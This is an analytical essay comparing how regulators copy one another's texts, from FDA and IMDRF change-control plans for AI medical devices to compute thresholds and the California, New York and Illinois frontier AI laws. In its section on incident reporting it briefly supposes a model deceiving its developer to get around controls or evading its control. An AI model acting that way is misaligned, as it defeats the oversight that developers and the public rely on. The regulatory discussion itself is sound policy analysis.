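The dispute over scope started when the draft appeared. McCarty (2025), in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances*, wrote that it "overlaps awkwardly" with the American approach. The FDA has one text for AI devices and a second for all other devices, including software without AI. The second one, which Innolitics transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024), dates from August 2024, and the agency listed it for completion in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The texts divide products differently:

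| Product | FDA text | IMDRF text |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray program that uses AI | Guidance on AI devices | N90 |
| Insulin dose calculator with a fixed formula | Guidance on all other devices | N90 |
| Electrode catheter | Guidance on all other devices | None |

The FDA's approach and N90 don't seem to be in serious conflict. The FDA helped lead the group that wrote N90, and both of its own texts are based on section 515C. King & Spalding observed that the agency had aligned some procedures in its AI guidance with the draft for other devices. Still, a company with both an AI program and a simple calculator would have the inconvenience of following two American texts but only one international one.

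The IMDRF kept the final version limited to software, though it repeated that change plans could be useful for other medical technology. The limit is easy to defend, because software makers change their products most often and a text for all devices would have had to deal with materials, factories and sterilization. But a country that copies only N90 will have no rules on change plans for hardware, whereas Japan's IDATEN has covered both software and hardware since 2020.

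### The draft on AI life cycles

The AI group's next project, N93, is a longer technical text that builds on N88. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft dated 7 April, divides the life of an AI device into eight steps, from planning to "sunsetting", when the maker withdraws it. An appendix links each step to the principles of good machine learning practice. The forum is now adding detail to a list whose first version came from three regulators in 2021.

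The group also describes a risk that a change plan does not handle well. Some devices contain another company's general-purpose AI model and may perform worse if that company changes it. Suppose the X-ray program used such a model to write a short note for the radiologist. The supplier could update the model at any time, but the maker's change plan would cover only changes the maker had thought of and tested. The maker could perhaps keep using a fixed version, if the supplier offered one.

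The group says generative, autonomous and adaptive models may need additional considerations that the draft does not fully cover. It also says the draft does not imply that countries' regulations are converging.

### National versions

Canada and Britain, which both helped write the joint principles, are closest to the American text. In its 2025 guidance on machine learning devices, Health Canada uses the American term and asks for the same three parts. The MHRA published the five principles in Britain as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). This gives British makers the term and an outline of the structure, but as guidance, it does not by itself change what British law requires when a maker updates a device.

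Singapore's device regulator, HSA, introduced a Change Management Program of its own design on 4 December 2024, the date on the FDA's final guidance (*Pilot run*, 2024). The program is optional and covers all software as a medical device, with or without machine learning. Singapore chose this wider scope 20 months before the IMDRF published N90. Makers enroll by uploading documents with an ordinary application to register a product or notify a change, then emailing HSA. Using existing applications probably made the program easier to start, because HSA did not need a new type of approval. Singapore's term, "pre-specified changes", is closer to the FDA's 2019 wording than to the FDA's later terms.

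The European Union put the idea into its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk must go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and the provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment.

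The EU's wording, "pre-determined" changes, is therefore close to the American term, but the EU has no separate plan or three-part structure. The wording was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which came after the FDA's 2019 paper and before the FDA's three-part draft of 2023. The Commission could have borrowed it from the paper, but the timing does not show that it did.

Even under the AI Act's rule, device makers still need a notified body's approval for significant changes under the EU's device regulation. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to amend that regulation would also allow changes agreed in advance, but it is not yet law, so the older rules still apply.

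China's regulator took a different approach in its 2022 guidance on AI devices, which separates algorithm updates from updates that only add training data. Makers must apply for approval of algorithm updates, and of data updates that change the program's performance by a statistically significant amount. The maker of the X-ray program could retrain it without approval as long as the results stayed about the same, but would need approval if retraining made the program clearly better. The guidance does not involve a plan that the regulator approves beforehand.

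| Jurisdiction | American term | American structure |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | In outline, as guidance |
| Singapore | No, "pre-specified changes" | No, a route through existing applications |
| EU, AI Act | In part, "pre-determined" changes | No |
| China, 2022 guidance | No | No |

South Korea and Australia belong to the group that wrote N90, and Australia's regulator, the TGA, publicized the consultation at home in *IMDRF Consultation on Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs)*. But helping to draft the text does not commit a regulator to adopting it. Japan is also a member, and under its own system makers must describe the finished change in advance, which N90 does not require.

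Both regulators that adopted the American structure had helped write the principles behind it. Singapore and the EU had access to the American texts but fitted planned changes into their existing procedures. Having an existing procedure may therefore affect a regulator's choice more than the date of the model text. A regulator with a working application form or conformity assessment can add planned changes to it and gains little from replacing it with the American format.

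## What regulators had adopted by September 2026

IMDRF texts have no legal force, so their effect depends on what each regulator does with them. IMDRF's latest annual report on this, dated 1 September 2026, covers 35 documents and 14 regulators. Twelve are members: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. The other two, Argentina and Saudi Arabia, are official observers.

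The regulators rate themselves. "Implemented" means that a regulator follows all relevant elements, concepts and principles of a document. "Partly implemented" means that it leaves some of them out or applies the document to a smaller range of products. "Not implemented" covers regulators that have not started as well as those that have started but not finished. A regulator can also answer "not applicable". These are the ratings for eight of the documents, with "not applicable" counted in the last column:

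| Document | Subject | Implemented | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N10 | Software definitions | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| N12 | Software risk categories | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| N67 | Machine learning terms | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| N88 | Good machine learning practice | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| N9 | Contents of device submissions | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| N13 | Contents of submissions for diagnostic tests | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| N43 | Adverse event codes | 11 | 3 | 0 |
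| N89 | Reliance playbook | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Britain gave the only "not applicable" answer in the table, on machine learning terms, although its regulator co-chairs the forum's AI group. The report does not include N90, the text on change plans, because it was less than four weeks old at the time.

### How far to trust the ratings

The word "relevant" leaves regulators a lot of discretion. The EU rates N10 and N12 as fully implemented, although its definition of medical software is broader than N10's and its Rule 11 leaves out the columns of N12's grid.

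Some ratings have changed even though the document stayed the same. The United States rated its use of N10 as partial in the 2024 IMDRF report, eleven years after an FDA official had led the group that wrote N10, and as full a year later. Its rating for N12 went from partial in 2024 to full in 2025 and back to partial in 2026. Australia rated its use of a 2016 document on device identification data as partial, then full, then not implemented. IMDRF publishes no reasons, so readers can't tell whether a regulator changed its practice or a different official filled in the form. In slides that IMDRF published, China rated itself as having implemented 16 documents and partly implemented 15, also without giving reasons.

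Regulators may also have a reason to be generous. In its reliance playbook, IMDRF suggests that regulators consult these reports when looking for a partner to rely on, so a high rating could make a regulator's approvals more useful abroad.

The totals have risen since 2024, but so has the number of regulators. The 2024 report covered twelve, without Russia and Saudi Arabia. The last column below counts only those twelve, to separate changes in their ratings from the effect of the newcomers:

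| Fully implemented | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, the original twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N10, software definitions | 8 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| N12, risk categories | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| N67, machine learning terms | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| N9, device submissions | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| N43, adverse event codes | 8 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Most of the apparent progress on N10 and all of it on N12 comes from the two newcomers. Among the original twelve regulators, N10 gained only the United States, while for N12 Australia moved up but Argentina moved down. The largest real change in the table is that the adverse event codes gained Brazil and Japan.

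The 14 regulators also chose to join the forum, so they probably favor common texts more than most regulators do. Ramaley (2026) describes a second body, the Global Harmonization Working Party, that has the same broad goal but a different view of who should take part. Some regulators outside the 14 also copy IMDRF texts. Nigeria's regulator, NAFDAC, acknowledges in its *Guidelines for Compilation of a Product Dossier for Registration* that it adopted the 2024 edition of N9.

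A full rating does not mean that a document works well. All 14 regulators use N12 at least in part, even though it is known to be coarse. IMDRF does not collect data on whether patients get safer devices, or get them sooner, where regulators have adopted its texts.

### Why file formats trail definitions

N9 and N13 are tables of contents for the file that a maker submits. They serve the same purpose as the GHTF's common file, the STED, but in much more detail. IMDRF approved the project at its first meeting, in Singapore in March 2012. According to Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy, the first edition came out in 2014, and the forum revised it in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

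IMDRF's *Non-In Vitro Diagnostic Device Regulatory Submission Table of Contents (nIVD ToC)* (2024) has six chapters: regional administrative information, the context of the submission, non-clinical evidence, clinical evidence, labeling, and quality management. Each heading has the same number in every country, so a submission to a country that does not need 1.02 goes from 1.01 to 1.03. The maker of the X-ray program would put its description under 2.04.01, the comparison with earlier versions under 2.04.04, the checklist of Essential Principles under 2.09, and the software tests under 3.05.05.08. It would skip the headings on toxicity and sterilization.

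Under each heading, IMDRF separates what all regulators want from what individual ones add. For example, every cover letter gives the device's name, but one for an American 510(k) notification also gives the device's class and the FDA panel responsible. The table sets where information goes but adds no requirements, and national rules take precedence where they conflict with it. The 2024 edition has a heading for a program's version history but none for a plan of future changes.

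Argentina, Australia, Britain, the EU, Japan and Switzerland rate N9 as not implemented. IMDRF gives no reasons, but four of the six regulators already had their own requirements for technical documentation. The EU's are in two annexes to its device regulation, and N9 itself refers manufacturers to those annexes. Japan still uses the STED. Swiss device law follows the EU's, and Britain's 2002 regulations are based on older EU directives.

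A regulator can adopt a definition by adding a few lines to its guidance, and the files it already holds remain usable. A new format takes more work, because makers have to rearrange their files and the regulator has to change its intake system and train its reviewers. The EU might also have to amend its legislation or persuade notified bodies to accept a layout that differs from the one in the annexes.

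Existing files cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Canada and the United States had their own formats too. Canada's regulator accepted the IMDRF table alongside its own format from 2019 and planned to require it from 1 January 2026, according to Prawdzik (2025) in *Health Canada Regulatory and Policy Updates*. Health Canada (2025) expected the change to save industry and the regulator time and money. Canada and the United States also each have a single regulator that receives the files, whereas in the EU they go to many notified bodies.

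The FDA instead uses an interactive PDF form called eSTAR that guides applicants through a submission and is compulsory for 510(k) notifications. In a joint pilot in 2023, the FDA and Health Canada both accepted the same completed form. Nine manufacturers volunteered. Pilgrim, Fitzgerald and Loh (2025), in *Health Canada Announces Second Pilot of Medical Device Licenses*, reported that one dropped out and that two had won authorization in both countries by the time the regulators shared the results. Users found the form intuitive, but Canadian staff who screened the applications saw no significant difference from ordinary ones. The small pilot showed that one form can serve two regulators, but not that it saves much time.

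A second Canadian pilot, for 30 participants, began in August 2025 and includes a tool that converts the contents of eSTAR into the IMDRF folder structure. The FDA's form and the international table are therefore still different formats, even though the United States rates N9 as fully implemented. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the forum's submissions group had also committed to making eSTAR a global resource. That would make an American form international, much as happened with the American change plan.

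Al-Faruque reported in September 2025 that the forum had closed the submissions group but still planned to test an electronic template with a few regulators and to update N9 and N13 "when necessary". Canada's requirement was due to begin three months later, so Canadian applicants now have to use a table that no standing group maintains.

### Codes that change every year

N43 is a list of codes for reporting adverse events, meaning incidents in which a device may have harmed someone or malfunctioned. The codes cover what went wrong with the device, what happened to the patient, how the maker investigated and what it found, and which part was involved. If the X-ray program missed a collapsed lung, the report might have one code for the wrong result and another for the patient's injury. Regulators can then search reports from many countries for the same fault without first translating and sorting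 them by hand.

Eleven of the 14 regulators rate N43 as fully implemented, and the other three as partly implemented. Pugh and Loh (2026), in *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*, consider it the most fully adopted of the forum's documents. They also note that Brazil's new system for reports from hospitals and users requires an IMDRF code. The FDA's electronic reporting system accepts the codes too, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA's eMDR System*.

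IMDRF changes the codes every year. Anyone can propose a change at any time. The forum's working group considers proposals that arrive by 1 September and publishes the new list and its decisions the following March. In the 2025 cycle it received 380 requests and accepted 128, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). IMDRF's release notes (2026) list 40 new terms, 171 modified and 4 retired. *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) reported 36 new terms, 56 modified and 8 retired for the year before.

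By contrast, N12 has not changed since 2014, although regulators use it almost as widely. A widely adopted text can evidently still be updated, as the codes are. IMDRF publishes one new list of codes for everyone on a known schedule, so no regulator has to give up a shared rule by switching alone, and manufacturers know when to expect changes. Each change is also small.

The comparison has limits because much less depends on the codes. When a code changes, a manufacturer has to update its reporting software, but a changed risk category could decide whether it needs an outside assessor, so manufacturers have more reason to contest it. The yearly revisions also mostly alter individual terms, while a new risk grid would be more like replacing the whole list.

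### Shared factory audits

The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality system covers the requirements of several regulators. They jointly recognize the private auditing organizations and check them every year. The regulators share a narrower task than under the 1998 agreement between the United States and Europe, which never worked for devices.

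The five regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and published the results in 2017 before approving the full program. IMDRF (2026) reports that, as of May 2025, the program had 15 auditing organizations and 7,357 sites, with 31,426 audits in 82 countries since January 2018. The quarterly figures start at 229 sites, but growth has slowed, and the last two quarters added only 37 and 40.

One reason is probably that only Canada requires the program, for devices in all but its lowest risk class, so many of the manufacturers that need it have already joined. Brazil may also start requiring it of foreign manufacturers, according to *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026). Because Canada requires the program, the number of sites is a poor measure of how much manufacturers like it.

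Regulators can also use the audit reports as affiliates, without helping to run the program. South Korea is one of eight affiliates. According to Roh, an official at its regulator, a review of documents that include an MDSAP report has been able to replace the first on-site inspection, which used to be mandatory, since December 2023. *Call to manufacturers* (2026), from the European industry association MedTech Europe, reports that South Korea and Britain are now interested in full membership and that regulators are exploring audits that would satisfy both MDSAP and the EU.

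The EU is only an observer. The December 2025 proposal to amend its device regulation would let the Commission decide on EU participation in such arrangements, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The law firm A&O Shearman names MDSAP as one of the programs the Commission could join.

Frequent software changes cause fewer problems for this kind of sharing than for product approval, because auditors look at how the maker of the X-ray program tests and releases new versions, and those procedures can stay the same through many retrainings. The audit does not show whether a particular version is good enough for patients.

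### When recognition lapses

Switzerland and the EU used to accept each other's device assessments under a 1999 mutual recognition agreement. On 26 May 2021, the EU's new device regulation replaced the directives on which the agreement's device chapter was based. The EU declined to update the chapter because Switzerland had not concluded a broader treaty on its relations with the EU. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty on the day the regulation took effect. Switzerland had already aligned its device law with the regulation, so differences between the two laws did not cause the lapse.

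From that day, the EU treated Swiss manufacturers like those from any other non-EU country, so they needed a representative in the EU and new labels. Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates, which it could do without the EU's agreement, but after a transition period it required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative. In November 2022, the Swiss parliament told the government to change the law so that Switzerland could also accept devices approved under non-European systems, such as the FDA's.

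Reliance is less fragile than mutual recognition in one respect, since a regulator can keep it going alone. In the playbook, IMDRF similarly advises regulators to check whether public information is enough before they negotiate an agreement, because agreements can take a long time. It also advises them to keep the power to change or end a reliance program. *Q4 2025 Continues with Commitments to Market Data Transparency* (Loh, 2026) treats reliance as a theme of 2025 and cites Malaysia's addition of Singapore's regulator as one example.

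The ratings for the playbook itself are a poor measure of its influence so far. Australia, Brazil, the EU and Singapore are the only four regulators that rate it as fully implemented, and IMDRF had used existing arrangements of all four as examples in the text. They were probably already doing what the playbook describes before it was written. Switzerland and Britain rate it as not implemented, although Switzerland has unilaterally accepted EU certificates since 2021 and the playbook also uses Britain's agreement with Australia as an example.

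### Relying on an approval of software that changes

IMDRF suggests Brazil's definition of an "essentially identical" device as a model for regulators that rely on foreign approvals. Under this definition, the device must have the same technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process, and safety and performance study results as the one approved abroad.

Suppose the FDA approved a version of the X-ray program that detects 92 percent of collapsed lungs, and retraining under the American change plan raises this to 95 percent. On a literal reading, the retrained program is a different device in Brazil because its performance results have changed, even though they only improved.

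IMDRF recommends that a relying regulator arrange to hear about later changes, for instance by requiring manufacturers to report them. That works well when the reference regulator reviews each change. Under a change plan, the FDA makes no separate decision about a retrained version, so Brazil would have no new decision to rely on. It could rely on the FDA's approval of the plan, but it would need to be satisfied with the plan's tests and pass marks, which it may never have seen.

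Differences between countries' change categories make this harder. The better version might need only a notification in Japan but a new approval in China. In N90, IMDRF warns that such differences can complicate both change plans and reliance. It says manufacturers must check whether their plans are compatible with the rules of countries where they certify their own devices, and it leaves them responsible for handling all such differences when they apply through a reliance program.

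None of the 35 documents in the implementation report sets out which changes need a new approval, so regulators have no common text on this to adopt.

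## 2019 to 2026: how AI definitions, compute thresholds and frontier laws were copied

Lawmakers who write general rules for AI have no equivalent of the IMDRF, where regulators draft common texts together, and have mostly borrowed from one another's laws and bills. The main exception is the definition of an AI system, which comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its members adopted the definition on 22 May 2019 as part of a set of non-binding principles on AI.

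### The OECD definition

The 2019 wording covers any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The X-ray program described earlier easily meets this definition because its maker gave it the objective of finding collapsed lungs and it makes a prediction about each image.

The US Congress used almost the same wording as the OECD's definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It added a sentence about how AI systems perceive their surroundings, turn those perceptions into models and use the models to suggest options. The FDA then used the Act's definition in its guidance on AI devices, which brought the OECD's wording to American device makers.

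The OECD changed the definition in November 2023. The explanation by the OECD covers five changes:

- Objectives can be explicit or implicit. The developers of a chatbot do not program its objectives directly, because the chatbot acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.
- The system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.
- The outputs include "content", so that the definition clearly covers programs that write text or make images.
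- "Physical" environments replace "real" ones, because virtual environments are real too.
- Systems vary in how adaptive they are after deployment. One example is voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

With the last change, the definition referred to adaptive software for the first time.

The OECD's member countries wanted other lawmakers to use its new definition of AI. They were due to review the whole set of principles within five years, but updated the definition first because the EU and Japan were working on AI rules. They adopted it on 8 November 2023, and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the EU would incorporate it. A month later, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with a definition very close to the OECD's. The OECD may also have borrowed from the EU, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal already listed "content" among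 the outputs of an AI system.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, used nearly the whole OECD text in its 2024 convention on AI. Other lawmakers copied parts of it:

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Environments | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual | Not mentioned |
| US statute, 2020, and FDA guidance | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual | Not mentioned |
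| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Content as well | Physical or virtual | Varies |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Content as well | Physical or virtual | Varies |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Content as well | Physical or virtual | Possible |
| South Korea's AI act, 2025 | Given | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual | Varies |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | No examples | Physical or virtual | Not mentioned |

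The American statute and the FDA kept the old wording, even though the United States, as an OECD member, had approved the new one. Only Congress can amend the statute. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and President Trump's January 2025 order both refer to the statutory definition, so the 2019 wording carried over from one administration to the next. South Korea's act combines the two versions.

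The difference probably matters little in practice. The OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the old wording arguably covers chatbots already. But a company could argue that "human-defined objectives" excludes a system that learned its objectives in training.

### Compute thresholds

The OECD's definition covers the X-ray program as well as the largest chatbots. To single out frontier models, lawmakers have used compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the count corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps". A developer can also estimate the count before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only after training.

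Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites a report in Time that quotes someone who attended the official briefing. According to this person, an administration official said the threshold would leave out existing models but would probably catch the next generation of the most advanced ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained with 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. The secretary of commerce was supposed to update the threshold later. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

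The EU chose 10^25 operations for its AI Act, a tenth of the American number. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", which the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describe as risks specific to the most advanced models that can significantly affect the EU market. *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, describes the amount of computation as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and calls the threshold an initial one. It does not explain why the EU chose 10^25. The European Commission can change the number, and it can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users or their results in capability tests.

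Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the federal threshold of 10^26 no longer had any force. A follow-up order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. In September 2025, California enacted a law on frontier models, SB 53, with the same threshold. It defined them as models whose training used "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The quoted words match the revoked order exactly, though California did not copy the lower threshold for biological models.

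The bill's supporters gave reasons for a high threshold. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the office of state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, as saying that companies above the threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. One of the bill's sponsoring groups added that smaller companies would have no burden. A somewhat higher or lower threshold would have fit these reasons equally well. Wiener had used 10^26 in a 2024 bill, when the federal order was still in force.

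New York's legislature initially set a combined threshold of more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, as Wiener's 2024 bill had. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. Illinois also adopted 10^26, without giving a reason in its bill.

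South Korea's officials compared foreign compute thresholds directly when setting their own. In the press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had considered advances in the technology and regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S." standard. An attachment lists the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations next to California's 10^26. The ministry chose 10^26 and said it had focused on promoting the industry rather than regulating it. It also left room for further criteria. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a draft notice adds risk-based tests to the count of operations.

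| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023, revoked 2025 | 10^26 | To catch the next generation of models and not existing ones |
| EU, 2024 | 10^25 | Computation approximates capability; the number is a starting point |
| California, 2025 | 10^26 | To cover only companies with very large training budgets |
| New York, 2026 | 10^26 | To match California |
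| Illinois, 2026 | 10^26 | None in the bill |
| South Korea, 2026 | 10^26 | Foreign practice and technical progress |

Laws with the same compute threshold can still count computation differently. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in California, though neither stage would exceed the threshold alone. The same developer would have exceeded the EU's threshold early in the first run. The EU also counts the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which California's law does not mention.

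None of the four later laws used the EU's threshold. The three American states regulate the same few companies, so they had little reason to set different thresholds. The Korean ministry knew both thresholds and chose the one that would cover fewer models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimated that only a handful of models were above 10^26, although more will pass it as training runs grow.

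### From a vetoed bill to three laws

Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, install shutdown mechanisms and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules had to rest on empirical evidence, and convened a group of experts. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, but it does not set safety standards.

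SB 53 was easy for companies to accept in one respect, because it copied what they were already doing. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily established the safety frameworks it requires as best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. Developers can also meet the law's requirement for a report on each new model with the "system card" or "model card" that many already publish with a release.

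New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final approval of the rewritten text to 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026.

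### The laws clause by clause

The table compares SB 53 with New York's rewrite as introduced (New York State Senate, 2026) and with Illinois's SB 315 as passed by the state Senate (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
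| Published framework | Ten topics, from 2026 | Same ten, "in detail", from 2027 | Same ten, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with summaries that computers can read |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
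| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states have two levels of duty. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold but earns $50 million a year has to report critical incidents and publish a short report on the model that covers points such as its intended uses. A developer that earns more than $500 million a year also has to publish a framework, summarize its risk assessments in each model report and regularly inform the state about risks from its internal use of models. New York exempts academic research by accredited universities.

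The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which the three states define in the same words. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

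The ten topics in a framework include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about it, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the content, so one company could treat a model as dangerous if it gives a novice any useful help with a biological weapon, and another only if it gives expert-level help. Both would comply as long as they followed their own frameworks. SB 53 is therefore closer to a documentation format, like the GHTF's common file for devices, than to a safety standard. New York requires slightly more, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

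#### Fifteen days or seventy-two hours

A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model or theft of its weights that causes death or injury. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a developer's logs give staff good reason on Monday morning to believe their model has done this, and they confirm it on Friday. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief, so it must report by Thursday morning, before it has confirmed the incident. New York's 72 hours run from either a reasonable belief or a determination that an incident occurred, so a cautious developer would count from the earlier point. California allows 15 days from discovery, so even if the clock starts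 on Monday, the developer has until the Tuesday two weeks later.

A company that has to report to all three states will presumably send them all the same report within 72 hours. California's later deadline then has little practical effect on a company that also operates in New York. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expected a global company to sell one version of a product that met the strictest rules.

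#### Audits in Illinois

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report covers the developer's internal controls, any material deviations from the requirements, and whether the developer has substantially complied with them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

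The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore find no violations at a developer with a weak framework. Device regulators' shared factory audits have a similar limit.

Illinois added outside audits to the requirements in California's SB 53. California had tried to require such audits first, in SB 1047, but left them out of SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed.

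### How deliberate the copying was

In his signing statement, Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states and argued that California had a role in shaping AI policy elsewhere while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's copying is the best documented. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the act on the condition that the legislature promise to bring it closer to California's. But she did not simply want California's law, as the memo's agreed terms also include the 72-hour deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New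 York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

New York's drafters worked closely from the Californian text. California's findings begin by declaring that the state leads the world in AI innovation and research, "through companies large and small" and its remarkable universities. New York's findings begin with the same sentence about New York. They also list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, although wildfires are more of a concern in California. New York's definition of an AI model copies California's phrase "engineered or machine-based system", which is not in the OECD's text.

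The evidence for Illinois comes mostly from the legislative text. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), a bill that went to committee in February, had the same title as California's act and proposed a public computing project called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. Legislators ended up using SB 315 instead, after Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 19 May that put the frontier rules into it (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates final passage to 29 May. A legislature could hardly have written and negotiated a new law on this subject in ten days, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as substantially modeled on the other two.

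SB 315 combines parts of both earlier laws. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, including a monthly update for employees who report a danger anonymously, while New York's amendment has no such section. Its registration rules, fees and higher fines for repeat violations follow New York's. New York's amendment and SB 315 also share a sentence that penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but neither defines that term. Both define a frontier model and a large frontier developer, so New York's drafters presumably merged the two terms, and Illinois's drafters copied the result.

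New York and Illinois can't have learned much from California's results. SB 53 had not taken effect when Hochul and the legislature reached their agreement in December 2025, and it had been in force for less than five months when Illinois passed its law. Coordination is a better explanation, since developers would find it much easier to comply with similar laws. New York could also change course easily because the RAISE Act had not taken effect, so no company had built procedures around it and the state had not started enforcing it. New York's legislature had passed its bill about three months before California's passed SB 53, but this head start gave it little advantage because no companies or other states were using its text yet.

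Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models nationwide, including in all three states. Congress may replace it with a formal one. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. It would create a single national standard requiring risk management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

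### The forecast of a Brussels effect

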